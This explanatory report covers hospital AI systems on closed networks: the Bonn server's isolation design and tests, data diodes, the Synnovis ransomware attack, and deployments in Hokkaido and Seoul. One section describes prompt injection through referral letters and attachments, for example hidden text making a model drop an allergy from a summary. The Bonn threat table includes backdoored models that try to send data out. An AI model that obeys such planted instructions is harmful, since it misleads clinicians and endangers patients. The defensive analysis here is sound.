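# Isolated AI systems in hospitals: what they can monitor, what they may not do alone, and who must authorise treatment

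## What isolation means in a hospital, and why some hospitals choose it

An isolated AI system in a hospital is software that runs on machines the hospital controls, with no open route to the internet. Hospitals use such systems to search records, draft documents and look for signs that a patient is getting worse. Usually the software may inform treatment but not start it, and a clinician makes the decision. This limit on what the software may do is separate from isolation, which restricts where patient data may travel.

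Suppose a patient is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At three in the morning the bedside monitor records a heart rate of 118, up from 85 at midnight. The monitor sends the number over the hospital's network to the health record system, the software that stores patient records and lets clinicians place orders. An AI model reads the new value along with the evening's blood results and the surgeon's note, and its estimate of the infection risk rises above the hospital's threshold. An alert appears on the nurse's phone. The nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor on duty, who opens the record and finds a draft order for blood cultures and an antibiotic. An order is an instruction to test, treat or medicate, and a draft has no effect until an authorised person signs it. The doctor notices an allergy, changes the antibiotic and signs.

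Network isolation concerns the middle of that path, where the heart rate reaches the model. The nurse would see the same alert whether the model ran in the hospital's basement or in a company's data centre in another country. Clinical authority concerns the end of the path, where treatment is ordered. Software that could sign its own order would have started the antibiotic before the doctor opened the record, whether or not the patient was allergic.

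Isolating a system from the network and requiring a doctor to authorise treatment are separate limits, and a hospital can impose either without the other. An intensive care unit might run an insulin controller on a machine with no network connection. The controller reads the patient's glucose and changes the infusion rate itself, so it could give a fatal dose even though no data leaves the room. A doctor in the same hospital might send another patient's notes to a commercial cloud model and get back a list of possible diagnoses. The model can only advise, but it could leak every record it receives, and requiring the doctor to approve any treatment would not prevent that.

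The term "air gap" ordinarily has to do with networks, but NIST's *logical perimeter*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, applies it to the point where a person with authority reviews a system's output before others receive it. In that sense, the doctor's signature on the ward would be an air gap even if the AI had full internet access.

### Degrees of isolation

An air gap usually means that a system has no network connection to outside networks, so data can cross only on physical media or through a strictly one-way link. A closed network is weaker isolation, because the hospital's machines can reach each other but not the internet. "On-premises" is weaker still, since it means only that the hospital houses the servers itself, whatever they connect to.

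| Arrangement | What can come in | What can go out |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud: a provider's servers, open to any customer | Requests and updates over the internet | Patient data, to the provider |
| Contracted private cloud: servers that serve one organisation only | Requests from that organisation, updates from the provider | Patient data, to a provider bound by the contract |
| On-premises with internet access | Updates, web pages and, potentially, attackers | Nothing has to leave, but data can |
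| Closed network | Requests from hospital machines, updates that staff bring in, traffic on any approved outside line | Answers to hospital machines, traffic on any approved outside line |
| True air gap | Files that someone carries in, or data on a one-way inward link | Files that someone carries out, or data on a one-way outward link |

People often call a closed network air-gapped, and the term is now used loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a reference page from a technology publisher, includes "logical air gaps", in which software separates systems that still share a network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) defines an air gap more strictly, as an interface where two systems have no physical connection and any logical connection "is not automated", which appears to exclude even the one-way link.

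Strict isolation is rare for AI that monitors patients because, as in the ward example, somebody would have to carry each heart rate to the model on a memory stick. A one-way link could deliver the readings automatically but could not carry alerts back, so a nurse would have to watch a separate screen. An AI that reads live records and sends alerts to phones needs a two-way network, and isolating it means closing that network to the outside. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a server of this type at University Hospital Bonn, which accepts requests only from the hospital's internal network.

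When hospitals do keep a true air gap, it is for their backups. The Japanese health ministry surveys hospitals every year about their cybersecurity, and 5,736 responded in spring 2026. The ministry's *「病院における医療情報システムのサイバーセキュリティ対策に係る調査」の結果について* (2026) reports that 3,297 of the 4,255 hospitals with electronic records held a backup offline. Such a copy can stay disconnected most of the time because nobody needs it from minute to minute.

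The word "sandbox" is similarly confusing because it can refer to computer isolation or to a legal arrangement. In computing, a sandbox is a restricted environment where software can run without reaching anything outside it. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes one inside Hokkaido University Hospital's closed network. When the hospital's AI writes a program to count or plot data, the program runs in a compartment that cannot contact the internet or the rest of the hospital except through interfaces that the developers prepared in advance. Running a program in this kind of sandbox does not exempt it from any law. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that suspends certain rules for a supervised trial. For instance, a regulator might let a company's software renew prescriptions for a few hundred patients while doctors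 check the results. That software does not have to be isolated and could run on a public cloud.

### What privacy law requires

Hospitals that isolate their AI usually give privacy as a reason, but US law does not require isolation. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a hospital may store or process identifiable patient data with a cloud company if the two sign a "business associate agreement". This contract sets out what the company may do with the data and obliges it to protect them. According to guidance from the federal health department, HHS, this applies to public, private and hybrid clouds. The hospital must still analyse the risks of the arrangement it picks, and the cloud company becomes directly liable under HIPAA if it fails to safeguard the data or report a breach. The law firm ZwillGen notes in its summary of the guidance that hospitals may also use providers that store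 records abroad, though they should weigh the location in their risk analysis.

Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, a review of the field, that cloud AI services which send patient data to external servers may violate HIPAA. The warning is right about a doctor who pastes identifiable notes into a chatbot whose provider has signed no agreement, but it doesn't hold for cloud services in general. HIPAA does not require an American hospital to keep its AI on a closed network, though doing so may be sensible.

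European Union law is similar in structure but stricter in tone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, places health data in a specially protected category. It requires a contract with any outside company that processes data on a hospital's behalf, and it restricts transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area. Member states may add further conditions. These rules do not impose a general ban on cloud processing, but they require a hospital to prove a good deal, especially when the provider is foreign. Nowak and colleagues cite confidentiality, sovereignty and compliance as the concerns, and write that hospitals in many countries do not permit external language models to handle clinical data, a restriction set by the hospitals themselves.

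The hospital's officers in Bonn were able to let the model process records with patients' names still in them because the data stayed in the building. The data protection officer still wanted an assessment of every relevant data flow and a 30-day limit on stored chats, because a conversation about a patient creates a new sensitive record even on a server inside the hospital. The information security officer required a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, consented on condition that the hospital would not use the system to monitor staff or require anyone to use it.

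### Custom in Japan

Japan is the clearest case of isolation by custom. Enda and colleagues describe the country's medical information systems as mostly on-premises and inside closed networks. Their own hospital processes patient data within its network, which rules out any AI service accessed over the internet. A hospital in this position has little choice about isolating its AI, because a model has to run inside the closed network to read the records.

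Japan's national policy is now moving away from isolated systems and towards the cloud. Japanese law sets a target of electronic records in nearly all medical institutions by the end of 2030 and names cloud computing as one way to reach it. The health ministry's briefing *電子カルテの普及について* (2026) includes a standard for record systems in clinics and smaller hospitals, which requires conforming products to run on a public cloud and keep the data in Japan. The ministry will also pay up to four fifths of the cost, to a maximum of 100 million yen, when a hospital adopts a cloud record system under the scheme in its *地域診療情報連携推進費補助金* notice (2026). *医療情報化推進方針* (2026), a policy text that the ministry put before an advisory council in August, to apply from 1 October, compares the existing on-premises systems to octopus pots, a Japanese image for people or departments shut off from one another.

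The government wants to replace the closed network, which is a legacy system, and no national rule requires hospitals to keep it. But replacement will take years. Few vendors offer cloud records to hospitals yet, according to the ministry's briefing, and for large hospitals the government aims only to have suitable products available by the end of 2030. University hospitals like Hokkaido's will probably keep running AI inside closed networks for some time.

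The new policy still treats the national border as a limit. Version 7.0 of the ministry's security guidelines, dated June 2026, calls for equipment that holds medical information to be where Japanese law applies and can be enforced. The ministry already doubts whether the wording fits practice. In its outline of the revision, *医療情報システムの安全管理に関するガイドライン改定について* (2026), it notes that some data, such as the results of certain cancer gene tests, are held abroad because Japan has too little capacity of its own, and it promises to review the rule.

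### Fear of attack

A hospital that follows every privacy rule can still lose its records to ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Ransomware has shut down care at some Japanese hospitals for long periods, and the ministry gives this as the reason for its yearly survey. Serious cases remain uncommon in any one group of institutions. In *医師会共同利用施設のサイバーセキュリティ*, 坂口 (2026) surveyed hospitals and testing centres run by Japanese medical associations, and 135 replied. About 11 per cent of these had found a virus on a workstation or similar device in the previous three years, none had suffered ransomware, and no incident had harmed a patient.

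Isolation addresses this fear by giving an attacker fewer routes in. But a supposedly closed network may still have outside connections, because hospitals add them over time, for example to laboratories, insurers and equipment makers who service their machines remotely. In the ministry's survey, 1,433 of the 5,736 hospitals, a quarter, said that they did not keep an up-to-date network map and a count of each department's outside connections, so they cannot be sure what they have closed.

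Hospitals that trust their network's isolation may also neglect security inside it. In the same survey, 2,146 hospitals did not regularly install security updates on their servers and PCs. This was true of 301 of the 590 hospitals with 400 beds or more (51%), compared with about a third of those with fewer than 200. The survey does not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that a large hospital runs hundreds of interconnected systems that an update might break, and a closed network makes it feel safe to delay updates.

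The health ministry concludes that most hospitals should hand the work to specialists. The new guidelines encourage cloud services because security takes expertise that hospitals lack, and the staffing figures support this: 1,494 of the surveyed hospitals had no dedicated information systems staff. For a 100-bed hospital without such staff, a well-run cloud service is very likely safer than a neglected on-site server. The argument is much weaker for university hospitals, since only 24 of the 590 hospitals in the largest size class had no dedicated staff. The survey does not compare malware infection rates in cloud and on-premises hospitals, so it does not show which arrangement suffers fewer attacks.

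AI models that find flaws in software strengthen the case both for and against isolation. When flaws are found faster, keeping a system out of attackers' reach becomes more valuable, but late updates become more dangerous, and isolated systems tend to get their updates late. In spring 2026 the Japanese government put together a package of measures against such models, while Anthropic was restricting access to one of them, Mythos, to large technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The ministry's advice to hospitals lists network separation as one of several layers of defence, alongside stronger login checks, access controls, prompt updates and offline backups.

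Nowak and colleagues designed the Bonn system on similar reasoning. A model on a hospital's own server still depends on open-source components, any of which might contain a flaw or a deliberate back door, and a single wrong setting can accidentally connect the server to the internet. The team therefore assumed that an attacker might already be inside the software, and built the network so that patient data could not leave it even then.

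## How the network boundary is built and tested

At University Hospital Bonn, staff paste a radiology report or a question into a chat page and get an answer from a language model. The model, the chat page and the supporting programs all run on one server in the hospital's data centre. Nowak and colleagues built the system so that patient data could leave the server only as an answer to the person who asked. They have published the design and the software, so other hospitals can copy the boundary or check it for weaknesses.

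### Three zones on one server

Each program on the Bonn server runs in a container, a compartment with its own limited view of files and network connections. The containers are spread over three network zones: an entry zone, an internal zone and an optional exit zone.

When a radiologist asks for a plainer version of a report to give to the patient, her browser contacts the entry zone. There, a proxy (a program that receives traffic and passes it on) accepts connections only from the hospital's own network. Off-site staff can join that network through a VPN, an encrypted connection over the internet. This keeps the public out, but someone with a stolen laptop and a working login might still get in.

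The proxy passes the radiologist's request to the internal zone, which holds the chat page and the model. This zone has no gateway, the device that most networks use to send data to other networks. If a program inside the zone tried to send the report to an internet address, the data would have no route. The proxy returns the model's answer to the radiologist over the connection that her browser opened.

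The exit zone is for requests that the server sometimes has to send to another hospital machine, such as the central directory of staff accounts when it checks a login. Nowak and colleagues call such an exit an airlock. The airlock can contact only a private address that the administrators have written into its settings, so it leads to another machine inside the hospital. A hospital that doesn't need the connection can leave it out.

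These zones depend on the container software, which could have a flaw or be misconfigured. The team therefore added firewall rules on the host, the operating system underneath the containers. The host blocks any traffic from the containers that the rules do not allow. An attacker who took over the chat page would control one container and would have to break out of it to change the rules.

Finally, a monitor checks whether a forbidden route to the outside has opened, and shuts the containers down if one has. This puts secrecy ahead of availability. A shutdown does little harm when the server only rewrites reports, since a radiologist can do that by hand. It would do much more harm if the same server monitored patients, because the alerts would stop too. A hospital that reused the design for patient monitoring would have to tell the wards about a shutdown at once and have a backup way to monitor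 patients.

### Testing that nothing gets out

If a blocking rule stopped working, the chat page would look the same and nobody on a ward would notice, so the Bonn software comes with automated tests. Some send traffic from inside the containers to public internet addresses and pass only if nothing gets through. Others compare the firewall's actual rules with the intended ones, including the address and port number of each permitted exit. Further tests check that the entrance refuses connections that are not on its list, that encryption meets a minimum standard, and that each container is attached only to its intended networks. Another confirms that the emergency shutdown stops the containers when a forbidden route becomes possible.

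The server passed every test, and the monitor recorded no outside connection during a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists. The tests are good evidence that the controls work as the team intended. The pilot is weaker evidence, because probably nobody was trying to break in. Hiring specialists to attack the server would be a harder test. But unlike a single attack exercise, the automated checks can run again after every update, when a changed setting might have reopened a route.

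Nowak and colleagues also list the threats they had in mind and the main defence against each.

| Threat | Main defences |
|---|---|
| A downloaded model contains hidden code that tries to send data out | No route out of the internal zone; the host's firewall |
| An open-source component carries malware | The host's firewall; the isolation monitor |
| An attacker tries to smuggle data out through the login airlock | A separate proxy for logins; a fixed address; a check of the directory server's identity |
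| An attacker takes over the chat page, then tries to take over the server | A hardened entry proxy; containers with few privileges; the host's limits on outgoing traffic |
| An attacker looks for passwords and encryption keys on the server | Secrets held in memory instead of on disk; read-only files; few places where programs can write |

The first two rows matter most for a hospital that runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bonn's pilot used DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer. The hospital cannot inspect 671 billion parameters for hidden behaviour, but with this design it does not have to trust the developer to keep patient data private, because a malicious model would have nowhere to send the data. The hospital still has to trust what the model writes, because the five threats cover stolen data and captured servers but not a patient receiving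 the wrong drug.

### Who had to approve it

The hospital had requirements beyond the technical work. The board of directors provided the money and the formal basis for running the server on clinical infrastructure. Besides the live audit, the information security officer wanted a separate document on the software's structure, access controls and security measures. For approval, the data protection officer required that chats be stored for no more than 30 days, and the works council banned monitoring staff, including collecting usage statistics for that purpose.

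The compliance department concluded that under the EU's AI Act the hospital was a "deployer", which uses an AI system, rather than a "provider", which develops one or puts it on the market. The hospital therefore focused on human oversight, telling people when text came from an AI, and training. Staff must complete a course on AI before they can use the system. Completing it adds their account to a group in the staff directory, and the chat page rejects anyone outside that group.

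The team defined the system's purpose as text support for radiology, without autonomous clinical decisions. That limit holds because the pilot system was a chat page that could not place orders, and because the hospital told staff to treat the model as an aid. The firewall does not enforce it. If a later version could write to the health record system, the clinical limit would need new controls, even though the network boundary would be just as strong.

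### One-way gateways and stricter air gaps

Bonn's boundary consists of software rules on a machine that is physically connected to the hospital's network. An administrator can change those rules, deliberately or by mistake. Stricter designs use hardware such as a data diode, which lets data flow in one direction only, usually over an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No change of settings can reverse the flow. Incoming and outgoing data therefore need separate paths, as New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, explains in its security manual.

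A diode's protection depends on which way it points. If it points inward, heart rates and blood results can reach an isolated AI, and no record can leave through the link, even if the AI's software is malicious. A harmful file could still get in. If it points outward, data can leave, but nobody can use the link to send in a command.

The second arrangement suits machines that act on the physical world. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in six other countries, covers systems that control physical equipment. It recommends that every connection start from inside the protected network, so that no entrance is open to outsiders. Bonn's server does roughly the reverse. It accepts requests from the rest of the hospital and blocks nearly all connections that the server itself would start. The difference makes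 sense because the agencies worry chiefly about an intruder taking control of equipment, while the Bonn team worried about records getting out.

The agencies' rule is weaker than a diode because a connection that starts inside can still carry replies back in. If a hospital put its infusion pumps behind a diode that only lets data out, an AI on the other side could read every pump's rate but couldn't send a command through the diode to change it. A nurse could still change a rate on the AI's bad advice.

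Diodes are one component of what security agencies call a cross domain solution, a system that controls data flow between networks with different levels of trust. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), such a system can connect otherwise isolated networks, even across an air gap. The 2019 version lists diodes alongside content filters, malware scanners and audit logs, and warns that security takes more than installing a diode. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) also states that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate risk. A hospital therefore still needs someone to decide which files may cross and to check their contents.

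The older alternative is to carry data across by hand, on discs or USB drives. The *SyBard Diode* product page from QinetiQ, a British defence company that sells diodes, describes this method as slow and hard to audit.

If Bonn had put its server behind a true air gap, no single wrong setting could have connected it to the internet, but radiologists could not have used it from their desks. They would have had to bring each report to a terminal on the isolated side and carry the answer back, and the server could not have looked up their logins in the hospital's directory. The tool saves a few minutes per report, so the extra steps would probably have removed the reason to use it. Even an air gap does not guarantee isolation, since attackers have crossed air gaps before.

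### The attack on a London laboratory

An AI server with no route out is unlikely to leak records to the internet, gives remote attackers few ways in, and keeps working when a cloud provider has an outage. But the hospital still depends on other organisations, and in London the failure of one of them disrupted care for months.

On 3 June 2024, criminals used ransomware to disable the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for hospitals and GP surgeries in south-east London. In the first week, the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 814 elective procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). By 22 September, the total had reached 1,710 procedures and 10,152 outpatient appointments, according to a later NHS England bulletin. Hospitals used more type O blood than normal because it suits most patients when matching is difficult. The rebuilding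 involved more than 60 core laboratory systems, by NHS England's count, and the blood transfusion systems were still out of service after sixteen weeks.

One patient died unexpectedly during the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that an investigation by King's College Hospital's trust found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls it the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The BBC also cites figures from the Health Service Journal, a trade publication, which counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, of which one involved severe harm, 14 involved moderate harm, and the rest were minor.

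If King's had been running a model inside a closed network to look for infections on its wards, the model would have kept working. So would a cloud model, since the attack was on neither. But both would have lacked the blood results that the laboratory could not send. Either could have warned a nurse about a rising heart rate, though the doctor would still have had to wait for the delayed blood test.

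A tighter boundary around the laboratory itself might have stopped the attack, depending on how the criminals got in. A laboratory that receives orders and returns results all day cannot cut itself off completely. Barriers between its internal systems might have limited the damage, and offline copies might have made rebuilding faster.

The attackers also stole patient data. In June 2026, two years after the attack, an Essex hospital trust became the latest to confirm that it was affected, as Scroxton (2026) reports in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*. A hospital's firewall does not protect records that the hospital has already sent to a supplier.

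In October 2026 a health system in New Mexico diverted ambulances and cancelled clinic appointments during a security incident, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026). A week later an incident at a refrigeration supplier affected cold-room controls at three sites of the French national blood service, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026). The guidance from the NCSC and its partners advises organisations to ask, before adding a connection, whether it creates a new dependence on an outside service and whether staff have a tested way to carry on by hand if it fails.

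### Errors, insiders and bad data

A firewall checks where data is going but does not check whether medical advice is sound. During the week that Bonn's monitor recorded no outside connection, some of the radiologists saw errors in the model's text that could have harmed a patient if uncorrected.

The network boundary does not stop wrong data. If a nurse puts one patient's label on another patient's blood sample, the result still comes from an approved machine over approved connections, and the model receives a valid number from the wrong patient.

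Isolation also does little to prevent misuse by authorised users. An employee with a working login can ask the model about a neighbour's illness and photograph the screen. Login rules and short retention periods limit how much one person can find, but detecting misuse usually requires checking who asked for what. The ban on usage statistics required by the works council in Bonn protects staff from surveillance by their employer, but it could also make an unusual pattern of searches harder to spot, depending on which security logs the agreement still allows.

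### Instructions planted in documents

A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can affect the model as though the user had typed it. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. The attacker does not need access to the model, only a way to put text into something it will read. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on AI security in healthcare, explains that because data and instructions share the same prompt, older attacks that tamper with stored data can become a way to instruct the model. It also warns that planted text in clinical language can influence treatment decisions or fabricate evidence.

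The Bonn and Hokkaido teams differ on how much this matters inside a closed network. Nowak and colleagues discuss it in relation to future agents, meaning models that carry out multistep work by calling tools such as search or record queries. They argue that an agent that deals only with internal clinical databases "processes trusted data", which lowers the risk of malicious instructions from outside. If the agent misbehaves anyway, the firewall stops it from sending anything out.

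Enda and colleagues accept that their model may follow instructions planted in an attachment, so they limit what it could then change. Any unintended changes could affect only the user's conversation and workspace, and any shared folders the user can write to. Neither users nor the model can edit the hospital's manuals and guidelines. The system also logs which tools the model called, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

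Referral letters count against the Bonn argument. A letter from another clinic arrives on paper, by fax or as a file, and the hospital adds it to the patient's record. It is then stored as internal data, but its author is an outsider whom the hospital may never have dealt with. The same is true of discharge summaries from other hospitals and forms that patients fill in. Reading such letters is also an obvious use for these systems. In one of the Hokkaido team's demonstrations, the model transcribed a scan of a synthetic referral letter and pointed out the abnormal laboratory values.

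The Bonn argument is still partly right. It is harder for an attacker to get text into a hospital's records than onto a public web page, and a model that cannot browse the web is not exposed to such pages. The firewall also blocks data theft, the most obvious purpose of an attack. But the argument shows only that the risk is lower. A hospital that treated every document in its database as trustworthy would be relying on the good faith of everyone who had ever added text to it.

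Hokkaido's approach treats the attack more realistically, but its limits protect files better than they protect patients. A planted instruction can still change the user's conversation, which is what the doctor reads. If hidden text led the model to leave an allergy out of a summary, no file would change and no data would leave the building, yet the doctor might prescribe the wrong antibiotic. Shared folders carry a different risk, because staff can save procedures there for colleagues to reuse and administrators can save them for the whole hospital. A corrupted procedure could therefore reach people who never opened the original attachment.

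The danger is also difficult to measure. *MPIB* (2026), which introduces a test of how medical models handle planted instructions, criticises the usual score, the share of attacks that the model obeys, because it gives the same weight to a model that changes its formatting as to one that gives dangerous advice. The paper also notes that models justify unsafe actions by citing the documents they have retrieved. The value of a citation therefore depends on its source, and a citation to one of Hokkaido's read-only guidelines is much more reassuring than one to the letter that contained the instruction.

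Hospitals could reduce the risk by labelling text according to who wrote it instead of where it is stored, and by not giving record-editing tools to any agent that reads outside letters. The best check at present is for a doctor to compare the summary with the original. That is easy in Hokkaido because users choose and attach the files themselves. The team plans to connect the model to the health record so that it can fetch a patient's notes on its own. A doctor may then receive a summary of letters she has never opened.

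## What an AI can do inside a closed hospital network

An AI inside a closed network can use only the model, documents and software that staff have brought in. It cannot search the web, download a missing program or pass a hard question to a stronger model elsewhere. These limits make it only slightly less useful for rewriting a report or looking up a rule in the hospital's manual, but they matter more when it has to answer an open clinical question or know about last week's drug warning.

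### The Hokkaido system

LLENS, the system at Hokkaido University Hospital, is a general-purpose agent that staff use through a web page. It went onto the hospital's network on 14 September 2026, and Enda and colleagues described it the following month. Everything runs on one server with eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors, which do most of the language model's computation. While handling sixteen requests at once, the processors draw about 2.3 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle.

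The model is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team compared it with two other open-weight models that would fit on the server, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. All three scored within a point of each other on the text-only questions of the 2026 Japanese medical licensing examination, so the team chose between them on practical features. Kimi K2.6 was the only one that could read images, which the hospital needed for scanned forms. It also accepted the longest texts and used the least memory, which left more room to serve several people at once.

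Kimi K2.6 scored 480 out of 500 on the full examination, well above the pass marks. The best cloud models on the public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 493. The 13-point gap is small, but good models are hard to tell apart when their scores are this close to the maximum. The examination was also two months before Kimi K2.6 came out, so its training data may have included the questions.

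Staff can attach files to a request, and the model receives either the full text of a file or none of it. If a file is too long, the model opens it with a program in the sandbox. The team chose not to send extracts because the model might answer as though it had read the whole document.

The model can list, search and read 7,954 reference files. They include the national fee schedule, guidelines on neurological disease and chest cancers, a standard scale for grading the side effects of cancer treatment, and the hospital's own manuals. Each file holds roughly the information needed to answer one question, such as a single section of a manual. The model cites the file's location so the user can open it.

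Programs in the sandbox cannot download missing packages, so the developers preinstalled the ones they expected staff to need. These cover statistics, charts with Japanese labels, medical images, text recognition and old Word and Excel formats. A researcher who needs something else has to wait until someone brings it in. The browser's speech recognition relies on a cloud service, so the developers installed a speech model on the server for dictation.

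### Answering questions from local documents

To test the document collection, the team wrote 180 questions in Japanese, 30 for each of six subject areas, and asked the model each one three times. Without any documents, the model got 10.7% right. It usually replied that the information was unavailable, which was the correct answer to only a few questions.

The team then tried fixed retrieval, a common method where a program searches once for the words in the question and gives the model the ten best-matching passages. Accuracy rose to 81.3%. With interactive access, the model searched the files itself. It could try different words, open more files or write a short program to go through the whole collection, and its accuracy was 97.2%.

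| Type of question | Number | Fixed retrieval | Interactive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 73 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Combine several sources | 39 | 91.5% | 98.3% |
| Filter or count | 30 | 16.7% | 87.8% |
| Recognise that the answer is not there | 18 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Read a figure or table | 11 | 81.8% | 100% |
| Identify the edition | 9 | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all the important improvement is in filtering and counting. A user might want every billing category in which a certain part of the hospital stay lasts at least 30 days, and ten retrieved passages seldom contain the whole answer. Even when the passages came from every relevant file, the model was right only 12 times out of 32. A hospital that relied on fixed retrieval could easily get a plausible but incomplete list.

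The result probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. The same people wrote the questions, built the collection and wrote the model's search guides. They also chose the proportion of counting questions, which affects the overall score. They compared interactive access with a plain, untuned keyword search, so a better retrieval program might have narrowed the gap. Because the test contained no patient data, they could use Claude, a cloud model, to draft the questions and reference answers, which they then edited.

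### Speed for one user

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When sixteen requests run at once, the Hokkaido server produces 908 tokens a second, or about 57 for each user. A lone user gets 119 a second if the model reasons before answering. A 600-token answer would take about 5 seconds on a quiet server and 11 on a busy one, which is faster than most people could read it.

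Real tasks take longer because the model also has to search, read and reason. Document questions took 26 seconds on average, and counting questions took about a minute. The speed test also used short requests. Given about 246,000 tokens, close to the longest text it accepts, the model took 42 seconds to start writing.

The server's memory limits how many people can do demanding work at the same time. It can hold about 695,000 tokens of active text, or about 43,000 for each of sixteen users. Only two users could work with texts of the maximum length at once, and a seventeenth simultaneous request would have to wait, however short it was. This is adequate for office work, but a hospital would need to plan the load carefully if it wanted the same server to read every patient's notes overnight.

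### What Hokkaido has not yet shown

The team demonstrated five tasks with synthetic data. In one, a staff member who had pricked a finger with a used needle asked what to do, and the model found the hospital's procedure and emergency contacts in 20 seconds. In another, the model graded the side effects of six chemotherapy patients in 87 seconds and quoted the criterion for each grade.

Each demonstration ran only once. A separate automated test ran 13 tasks four times each and checked whether the model used the expected tools, but not whether its answers were right. The model used the expected tools in every run of 12 tasks. In the remaining task, plotting patients' falls, it failed to give the user the finished chart in two of the four runs.

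Nobody has yet published how the hospital's staff use LLENS, whether it saves them time or whether patients benefit. The developers have an interest in the result, since the lead author founded the company that helped build the web application. They plan to study the time spent on routine data entry first and patient outcomes later.

Until the planned link to the health record system is ready, a doctor who wants a summary of a patient's stay must export the notes and attach them, which takes up some of the time the summary saves.

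### Rewriting text and drawing conclusions

The pilot in Bonn gives better evidence about everyday use because radiologists tried the system on their own work. For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists, mostly trainees, could use ten ready-made prompts whenever they wished. Nowak and colleagues then asked them to rate each prompt they had used and to report critical errors, defined as false or missing statements that could harm a patient if uncorrected.

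| Task | Users | Median quality, 0–10 | Users who saw a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a conclusion from the findings | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Correct and improve a report | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Suggest diagnosis codes | 9 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Put a CT report into a standard structure | 5 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Correct grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Apply radiology guidelines | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Simplify a report for the patient | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
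| Write a follow-up report | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Draft an email | 5 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Translate | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |

The model did best when it only had to rework the radiologist's text. Mistakes in reworked text are also easier to catch, because the radiologist's original is on the screen. Writing a conclusion requires deciding which findings matter, and the radiologist has to repeat that step to check the result. Diagnosis codes had a similar drawback. Radiologists liked the idea, but they found that checking suggested codes saved little time over looking them up.

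The numbers are too small to give reliable error rates. Only two people tried translation, and the survey counted radiologists who had noticed an error, not reports that contained one. DeepSeek-R1, the model used in the pilot, is also out of date. Still, the difference between rewriting and drawing conclusions probably holds for newer models, even if both kinds of error become rarer.

Treatment advice requires still more judgement. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested two small open-weight models on an ordinary notebook computer at a hospital in Mainz. The models advised on the cases of 17 cancer patients. The hospital's tumour board, the specialists who plan treatment together, saw this advice only after reaching its own decision. One model flagged a scan finding that nobody had followed up, and the board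 amended its recommendation. But board members marked that model's advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings, and the other model's in 17%. Neither model had access to the text of any guideline, and both were far smaller than Hokkaido's, so a larger local model with access to guidelines would probably do better.

### Putting the model inside the record system

Staff who use a separate chat page have to copy text in and out of it. University Medicine Magdeburg, also in Germany, launched such a page in March 2025 with Llama 3.2 90B, an open-weight model from Meta. Two months later, Grünig (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, surveyed the page's 322 registered users and received 91 complete replies. Forty respondents (44%) reported that the system saved them at least half an hour a week. The share among all users is probably lower,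 because enthusiasts are more likely to answer a survey. The time savings are also users' own estimates, since nobody timed the work.

Twelve users complained of false answers, such as invented references. Others asked to be able to upload PDF files, or for a link to the hospital's information system to help them write doctors' letters. Hokkaido's system already reads attached files, but the link to patient records is harder to build.

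Severance Hospital in Seoul started with that link. South Korean rules require hospitals to keep medical records on domestic servers or clouds, which ruled out foreign services such as ChatGPT. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the hospital's alternative, Y-KNOT. Its model has eight billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Hokkaido's, and the team trained it on Korean and English medical text. The project cost less than 1.5 million dollars and took about five months to reach first clinical use.

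Y-KNOT drafts summaries for patients leaving the emergency department and background assessments for patients due to have an anaesthetic. An emergency doctor requests a draft by placing an order in the record system, much as she would order a drug. The software collects the relevant records, puts several separate questions to the model and assembles the answers. The draft appears in a window where the doctor can accept, edit or reject it. Anaesthetists get their drafts automatically, on a schedule tied to planned operations.

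Doctors never write instructions to the model, so they need little training and have fewer chances to misuse it. The team also excluded anything that required medical judgement, such as the anaesthetist's opinion or advice on medication before surgery.

Before the launch, two doctors rated 100 drafts of each type. Emergency summaries averaged 4.73 out of 5 for safety, and anaesthetic assessments averaged 3.88. Of the 200 ratings of anaesthetic drafts, 33 predicted that the draft would make decisions worse and 69 that it would help. A background summary can evidently mislead even when it offers no opinion. The hospital put both tools into use after showing staff the results and examples of errors.

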